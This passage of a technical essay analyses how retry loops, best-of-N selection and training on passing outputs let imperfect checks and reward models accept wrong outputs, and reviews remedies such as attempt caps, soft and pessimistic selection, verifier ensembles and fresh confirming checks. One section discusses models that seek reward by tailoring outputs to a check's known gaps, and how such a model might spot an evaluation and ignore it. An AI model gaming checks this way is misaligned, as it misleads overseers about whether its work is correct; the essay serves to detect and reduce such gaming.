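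Many coding systems show the model why its last attempt failed and prompt it to revise. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the model receives information about the check.

Without feedback, the coin program's chance of getting all 20 answers right is about one in a million per attempt. If the developer reports which answers were wrong and the program reverses them, its second sheet is perfect, but it will still average 10 out of 20 on new questions. The second sheet depends entirely on the answer key, yet the program has no beliefs about a grader and no desire for its approval. Whether the program "aims" at the check depends partly on the definition. Its revision rule steers the output towards a pass, which independent sampling can't do, but the program isn't a reward-seeker as Højmark and colleagues use the term.

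For a real model, feedback may make passes either more or less trustworthy. A message about an empty list can lead the model to fix the underlying fault, or to add a special case that satisfies one test. In the earlier task, the generator succeeds 1% of the time and 34% of passes are correct. If feedback raises the chance of a correct pass to 20% and of a false pass to 5%, then 80% of passes are correct. If it instead raises the chance of a correct pass to 5% and of a false pass to 20%, only 20% of passes are correct.

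Stroebl and colleagues distinguish resampling from critiquing and refining a single solution, though they note that developers can combine the two. Their false-pass rates come from independent samples, so the rates don't show which of these outcomes is more common when a model sees its failures.

### Training on outputs that passed

Selection can also change the generator if developers train it on outputs that passed. In the first retry-loop example, false passes made up 4% of the drafts but 17% of the programs that passed. Suppose a developer trains the generator on those passing programs until it writes only programs like them, in the same proportions. A single draw is then a false pass 17% of the time instead of 4%, even if the developer removes the loop.

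This training is still useful because it also makes correct programs more common. The greater danger is that the mistakes spread to other tasks. If many of the false passes ignore empty lists, the model may learn to ignore them everywhere, even on tasks where it used to handle them properly. Stroebl and colleagues warn that such datasets may contain wrong solutions labelled as right, and that models trained on feedback from imperfect checks may learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses.

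Rao and colleagues tested how the number of attempts affects this kind of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer passing solutions to failing ones, and measured its average score on five mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 17.9.

| Attempts per problem | Training pairs | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 |
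| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 |

Three times as much data produced a slightly worse model. Rao and colleagues attribute this to "lucky guesses", solutions with the right answer but broken logic. Their human reviewers had found more of these on problems that needed more attempts.

That explanation is plausible, but another follows from their own theory. They show that learning a rare solution requires a larger change to the model, even if the solution is correct. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from one in two to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37, while raising it from one in 16 requires at least 2.18. Larger changes can make training unstable. We can't separate this effect from that of false passes using the benchmark scores. All four trained models still did better than the original.

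In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical result that limits how easily rare false passes become habits under ordinary reinforcement learning. They study policy gradient methods, which train a model to produce outputs with above-average reward more often. In these methods, each output influences training in proportion to its current probability. They prove that if a grader is wrong only about outputs that the starting model almost never writes, training with that grader gives nearly the same model as training with a perfect one.

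The guarantee applies only if the wrongly rewarded outputs are extremely rare when training starts, and the limit on their total probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. With the other quantities in the formula set to 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is about one in a million for one unit of training time and about 4 in 100 billion for two. The proof also assumes a single prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network. Still, it gives a reason to expect that training won't make an extremely rare output common just because the check wrongly passes it.

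Filtering removes much of this protection. If a developer samples solutions to each problem until one passes and keeps that one, a false pass that took 1,000 attempts to find counts as much as a correct solution found on the first. When many attempts are allowed, the training data therefore includes rare mistakes that would have had little influence under policy gradient training.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

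A developer could start by turning off selection and examining single draws. If gaming comes from selection alone, any false passes in these draws should come only from the generator's ordinary mistakes. A false-pass rate much higher than those mistakes would produce suggests that training or the prompt has already shifted the generator towards the check. Comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would help establish the ordinary rate.

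Next, the developer can use a large pool of single draws to simulate selection with different attempt budgets and compare the results with the live system's. If they match, selection explains why gaming is more common among returned outputs than among single draws, but not why single draws contain gaming at all. If the live system returns more gamed outputs than the simulation, information about the check is probably reaching the generator between attempts.

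With a pass-or-fail check, this comparison has to be made within a single task, because false passes can become more common across many tasks as the easy ones finish and the harder ones remain. An increase in false passes over repeated runs of the same task indicates feedback.

The most informative test is to vary which check the generator is told about and see whether its single draws change. Suppose suite A never tries empty lists and suite B never tries decimals. The developer tells the model about A in half the runs and B in the other half, then grades every output with a much more thorough suite. A reward-seeker should make more mistakes with empty lists when it expects A, and more with decimals when it expects B. A model with a fixed habit should make the same mistakes in both cases.

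| Explanation | Gamed outputs among single draws | False share of passes as attempts on one task continue | Single draws when the described check changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Ordinary rate | Stays constant | No change |
| Failure messages | Ordinary rate on first attempts | May rise or fall | No change on first attempts |
| Habit from training on passes | Raised | Stays constant | No change |
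| Reward-seeking | Raised if the model expects a faulty check | Stays constant without feedback | Change to suit the check |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so a real system may show a mix of the patterns. The prompt must also state the full task clearly in both conditions. Otherwise, a model told only about whole-number tests might reasonably infer that the user doesn't need decimals.

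A positive result would be more convincing than a negative one. A reward-seeker might ignore the description because it looks like a test, the problem that led Højmark and colleagues to change beliefs through training instead of the prompt. It might also rely on a general idea of what test suites tend to miss, and then its outputs would stay the same whichever suite the developer described. A small effect could also be missed, since a developer would need about 2,300 outputs for each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in gamed single draws from 1% to 2%.

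## Which remedies work under which kind of error?

Most remedies either weaken the selection or improve the check. Each suits a particular pattern of errors, so whether it works is evidence about the errors. For example, if allowing fewer attempts improves the winners, the errors can't be both log-concave and independent of quality, because with such errors extra attempts would never make the winner worse.

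### Capping the attempt budget

Gui and colleagues chose caps on the number of draws in four steps.

1. Split a task's prompts in half, and grade all 32 responses to each prompt in one half against the true standard.
2. Compare the average accuracy of the four top-scoring responses with that of all 32.
3. If the top four are worse, set the cap at the budget that gave the best accuracy. Otherwise keep 32.
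4. Test the cap on the other half of the prompts, then swap the halves and repeat.

Step 4 matters because picking the best of several budgets is itself a selection, so the chosen budget tends to look better than it is when judged on the data used to pick it.

Averaged over all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using 32 draws. On the six combinations where the top four were worse than average, the gain was 9.24 points. These six gains account for the whole average, so the caps had almost no average effect on the other 59 combinations. A softer selection rule did about as well, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.16 on the six.

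When Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B were the reward models for programming problems, the best budget was a single draw, which means not using the reward model at all. Error that is independent of quality can't explain this, because selection would then do at least as well on average as a random draw. These reward models must have made errors that favoured wrong programs.

When the errors are harmless, capping the number of draws lowers the winner's quality. In the earlier example with equal variances, stopping at 10 draws instead of 1,000 lowers it from 2.29 to 1.09. With a pass-or-fail check, a cap reduces false passes only by leaving more tasks unsolved.

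*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a method for stopping training early that provably avoids a fall in true performance. In experiments with agents trained on imperfect rewards in small artificial environments, true performance rose and then fell in only 19.3% of cases.

### Stopping without graded outputs

Grading outputs is often expensive, so Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores.

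1. After each new draw, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the cluster with the higher mean as the correct outputs and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower cluster has the larger spread, calculate n*, the number of draws at which the top wrong score should catch up with the top correct one.
4. Stop once the number of draws has reached both n* and 32, and return the highest-scoring output so far.

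They tested the rule with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model for which downturns were especially common. On problems with a downturn, the rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-N and used far fewer draws. On the other problems, it didn't improve accuracy, as expected.

The rule depends on step 2, and it makes the wrong decision if incorrect outputs score higher on average. If incorrect outputs also have the larger spread, every extra draw makes the result worse, but the rule never stops early because the lower cluster has the smaller spread. If they have the smaller spread, accuracy would eventually rise towards 100%, but the rule may stop before it does. The two clusters might also have nothing to do with correctness, for instance if one contains long answers and the other short ones.

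Yano and colleagues argue that such mix-ups are rare because reward models are well trained, and they add a safeguard. But among the reward models that failed on programming problems, most usually ranked wrong programs above correct ones, and all did best with one or two draws, far below the rule's minimum of 32. The rule seems best suited to a check that ranks ordinary outputs well and fails only among the top scores.

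### Selecting in proportion to the score

In soft best-of-N, the developer draws N outputs, scores them, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(sU), where U is the score and s sets the strength of selection. At s = 0, every output is equally likely to be picked. As s grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N, which always returns the top scorer. The four summaries in the first example scored 65, 86, 63 and 70. With s = 0.1, their chances of selection are 9%, 70%, 7% and 14%.

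Khalaf and colleagues choose s with an algorithm called HedgeTune.

1. Collect a sample of outputs that have both a score and a rating of true quality.
2. Replace each score with its rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. Calculate how the average true quality of the selected output changes with s.
4. Find the value of s at which a small increase no longer changes it.

At that value, rank and true quality have zero covariance among the selected outputs, so favouring higher ranks more strongly would bring no further gain.

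HedgeTune can also set N for ordinary best-of-N, or the average number of outputs for a variant called Best-of-Poisson. In that variant, the developer draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many outputs. The average needn't be a whole number, so the developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment in which the reward model was misleading only among the top 5% of responses. Soft selection with a tuned s gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws. With reward models they trained themselves, tuned soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-N curve without the later fall. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was s = 0, which chooses a response at random.

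When soft selection uses many draws and replaces scores with ranks, setting s = 10 makes the highest-ranked outputs about 10 times as common as they were. A budget cap of 10 draws (best-of-10) has almost exactly the same effect, so it is unsurprising that the two remedies gained about the same amount in the experiment by Gui and colleagues. The cap takes less compute because it needs only 10 draws. With raw scores instead of ranks, soft selection protects less, because a single output with an enormous score can still get nearly all the probability.

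HedgeTune can also settle on the wrong setting if quality changes direction more than once, as it does with the check that gives a 5-point bonus for a quirk. The point where quality stops changing could be the first peak or the bottom of the dip.

### Limiting how common any output can become

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a pessimistic rule called InferenceTimePessimism. Its caution setting, β, is separate from the number of draws.

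1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the threshold c at which max(0, U − c)/β averages 1 over these outputs.
3. Draw a second batch, and accept each output with probability proportional to max(0, U − c).
4. Return the first output accepted, or one extra draw if the rule accepts none.

If the four summaries are the scored outputs and β is 10, the threshold is 61, and the weights for scores of 65, 86, 63 and 70 are in the ratio 4 : 25 : 2 : 9. Above the threshold, an output's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas under soft selection it rises exponentially.

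The rule therefore limits how much more common any output can become. If scores run from 0 to 100 and β is 10, an output can become at most 11 times as common. Suppose one output in 10,000 is worthless but scores 100, above everything else. Best-of-10,000 returns such an output 63% of the time, and the pessimistic rule does so about 0.1% of the time. But the rule limits equally rare brilliant outputs just as much, because it can't distinguish them from the worthless ones.

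Huang and colleagues measure the check's error by ε, the root mean square error over the generator's ordinary outputs. This average can be small even if the check makes rare, large errors that matter for best-of-N. For example, ε is 0.02 if one output in 100 has an error of 0.2 and the rest have none, or if one output in 2,500 has an error of 1 and the rest have none. In general, one output in N can have an error of ε√N without raising the average above ε. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from best-of-N grows at about this rate.

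For the pessimistic rule, they prove that the expected loss compared with a good way of choosing outputs is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

C measures how much more common the good outputs have to become. If they make up 10% of draws and the comparison always picks one of them at random, C is 10. The second term is the loss from caution, and the third is the loss from errors. N doesn't appear, so once N is large enough for a given β, further draws can't push the loss above this limit.

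With the best choice of β, the pessimistic rule guarantees a loss at most proportional to the error ε. Best-of-N with the best choice of N has a weaker guarantee, proportional to ε^(2/3), unless the generator meets a stricter condition. Making the error 1,000 times smaller therefore lowers the limit on loss 1,000-fold for the pessimistic rule but 100-fold for best-of-N. These guarantees don't require light tails or independence, so they also cover errors that favour bad outputs.

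In an experiment on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic rule rose and then stayed nearly level. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

The pessimistic rule can also do worse than best-of-N when the check is accurate among the highest-scoring responses. Wachi and colleagues tested a version of the rule on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They generated 256 responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and removed those that a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, classified as unsafe. When best-of-N used a reward model called Beaver to select from the rest, the share of unsafe responses rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. The pessimistic rule stayed closer to the original rate. But with a Skywork reward model, the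 rate for best-of-N fell to 6.8% at 256 draws, compared with 8.7% for the pessimistic rule.

With a pass-or-fail check, the pessimistic rule gives every passing output the same weight. It can't raise the share of those outputs that are correct, so the ceiling doesn't change.

In training, a similar limit can replace the KL penalty, which heavy-tailed scores can defeat. Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier construction, a model makes some outputs 10 million times as common, so that they appear in 1% of cases. The KL divergence is only 0.15, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5.

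### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a rule that moves between soft and pessimistic selection for each prompt.

1. Draw N outputs and rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N, and measure how closely they crowd towards 1. The measure, κ, is the average of log((1 − r)/(1 − U)) over these scores, where r is the next score below them.
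3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts.
4. Select an output at random with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)sU)^(1/(α − 1)).

As κ grows, α rises from close to 1 to close to 2, and the weights change from nearly exponential, as in soft selection, to nearly linear, as in pessimistic selection. For example, if the top four scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84 and the next is 0.80, then κ is about 1.26. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.93 and selection is cautious.

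Hsu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. They report that ordinary and soft best-of-N typically became less accurate when the number of draws was large, while pessimistic selection stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimistic selection and avoided the decline.

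These results are encouraging, but they don't test the account based on heavy-tailed error. Hsu and colleagues call a tail "heavy" when many scores lie close to the maximum, but that doesn't directly measure the check's errors. Best-of-Tails would treat the two normal checks the same way because their score distributions are identical, even though one selects good outputs and the other selects bad ones.

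κ also depends on how the scores are scaled. If a developer replaces every score U with 1 − (1 − U)², the outputs keep the same order and best-of-N picks the same winner, but κ doubles, so Best-of-Tails becomes more cautious. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is unreliable with fewer than 50 draws or when the scores form several clusters. Developers should treat the rule as a useful heuristic and test it against graded outputs.

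### Clipping the scores

Clipping caps scores at some limit. It changes what best-of-N selects only by creating ties at the limit, which the developer then breaks at random.

The right limit depends on the errors. Suppose 30% of outputs are correct and have quality 1, while the rest have quality 0. The table shows the winner's accuracy after very many draws. All errors have a standard deviation of 1 in one column, while the other column raises this to 1.5 for errors on wrong outputs.

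| Scores clipped at | Equal errors | Larger errors on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 30% |
| 4 | 95% | 13% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% |

A limit of 1 keeps the second check from failing but gives up most of the gain the first could have achieved, while a limit of 4 gives up little of that gain but is far too high for the second check. A developer therefore needs graded outputs to choose the limit, just as for a budget cap.

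### Better tests and more verifiers

Extra tests improve a pass-or-fail check only if they reject wrong outputs that the existing tests accept. The program that returns the middle entry of a list would pass another thousand tests with odd-length lists but would probably fail one with an even-length list.

When new tests do cover the gaps, the gain can be large. Suppose the generator solves a task 1% of the time. If the check accepts 2% of wrong outputs, 34% of the passing outputs are correct. If better tests reduce that 2% to 0.2%, the share of passing outputs that are correct rises to 83%. No stopping or selection rule could achieve that on a single task, because the passing outputs all have the same score.

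With graded scores, a developer can average several verifiers. If each has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of k verifiers has error variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

In the example with equal variances, the winner of 100 draws has a quality of 1.77 with one verifier. Averaging four verifiers with independent errors raises this to 2.24, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.97. Adding verifiers can't remove an error they all share, such as a tendency to overrate confident nonsense.

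Averaging verifiers' scores is a weak defence against heavy-tailed errors, because one enormous error can dominate the average. Suppose each of three independent verifiers has an error above x with probability 1/x³. A single verifier's error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 outputs, and the average error of the three exceeds 10 about once in 9,000. The median error exceeds 10 only about three times in a million, because at least two verifiers have to make large errors on the same output. Even the median has a power-law tail, so the gain from selection would still disappear when selecting from enough outputs.

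Gui and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced some forms of overoptimisation. In the title of another paper they cite, Eisenstein and others write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. The formula predicts this partial reduction when verifiers share some of their errors.

### When two checks share their mistakes

Suppose two checks each accept 2% of wrong outputs and all correct ones. If their errors are independent, a wrong output passes both with probability

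0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

If their false passes have correlation ρ, the probability is 0.0004 + ρ × 0.02 × 0.98. The table applies this formula to the task that the generator solves 1% of the time.

| Correlation between false passes | Wrong outputs that pass both | Correct share of outputs that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 81% |
| 0.44 | 0.90% | 53% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 34% |

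Even a correlation of 0.1 makes false passes six times as common as the simple multiplication suggests.

The available measurements suggest that AI judges are substantially correlated. As noted earlier, nine leading judges are about as useful as two independent ones. By the averaging formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. A test suite and an AI judge might be less correlated, because the suite runs the program while the judge reads it. But a program that fails only in some obscure case could pass both.

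A developer can measure how much two checks' errors overlap by running the second check on wrong outputs that passed the first. About 2% will pass if the errors are independent, and about 45% if their correlation is 0.44.

Two checks don't always reinforce each other. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, the filter made the same mistakes whichever reward model came next. With 256 draws, it left only unsafe responses in about 1.6% of cases. The results differed when both safe and unsafe responses passed the filter. In 11.7% of all cases, both kinds passed and Beaver selected an unsafe one, compared with 5.3% for Skywork. A second check that ranks outputs can therefore favour the first check's false passes, while one that only rejects outputs never adds to them.

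### Confirming the winner with a fresh check

A fresh check is one that played no part in choosing the winner. If its errors average zero and are independent of the first check's, its score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. In the example with equal variances, the winner of 100 draws averages 3.55 in score and 1.77 in quality. A fresh check with the same accuracy would also score these winners 1.77 on average. Shrinkage gives the same figure, but only if the developer knows the variances.

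The fresh check hasn't improved the winner, whose quality is still 1.77. To get a better winner, the developer could score all 100 outputs with both checks and choose the one with the highest average. This raises the winner's quality to 2.05, but its average score is 3.07, which again overstates its quality. Because the second check helped choose the winner, the developer needs a third check for an unbiased estimate.

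With pass-or-fail checks, confirmation can at least keep bad outputs from being used. Suppose a generator solves each of 100 tasks on 1% of attempts, and the developer retries each task until an output passes a check that wrongly passes 2% of bad outputs. About 34 of the accepted outputs will be correct and 66 wrong. An independent second check with the same false-pass rate will remove all but one or two of the wrong ones, but the developer will still have correct outputs for only 34 of the tasks.

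If the developer instead keeps trying until an output passes both checks, about 96 of the 100 tasks end with a correct output. This takes about 96 attempts per task on average, up from 34. The second check is now part of the selection, and the rate at which wrong outputs pass both checks now limits the share of final outputs that are correct.

Wachi and colleagues' experiment shows why an outside check is useful. As the number of draws grew, Beaver's scores for the selected responses rose, but GPT-5 mini, which took no part in the selection, gave them lower ratings for quality and safety. A developer who looked only at Beaver's scores would have concluded that the responses were improving.

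A fresh check is less useful if it shares the first one's mistakes. In the example with 100 draws, if the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.44, the fresh check gives the winners an average score of about 2.55, although their true quality averages 1.77. Nearly half of the original overestimate remains, and agreement between the two checks would make that overestimate look more credible.
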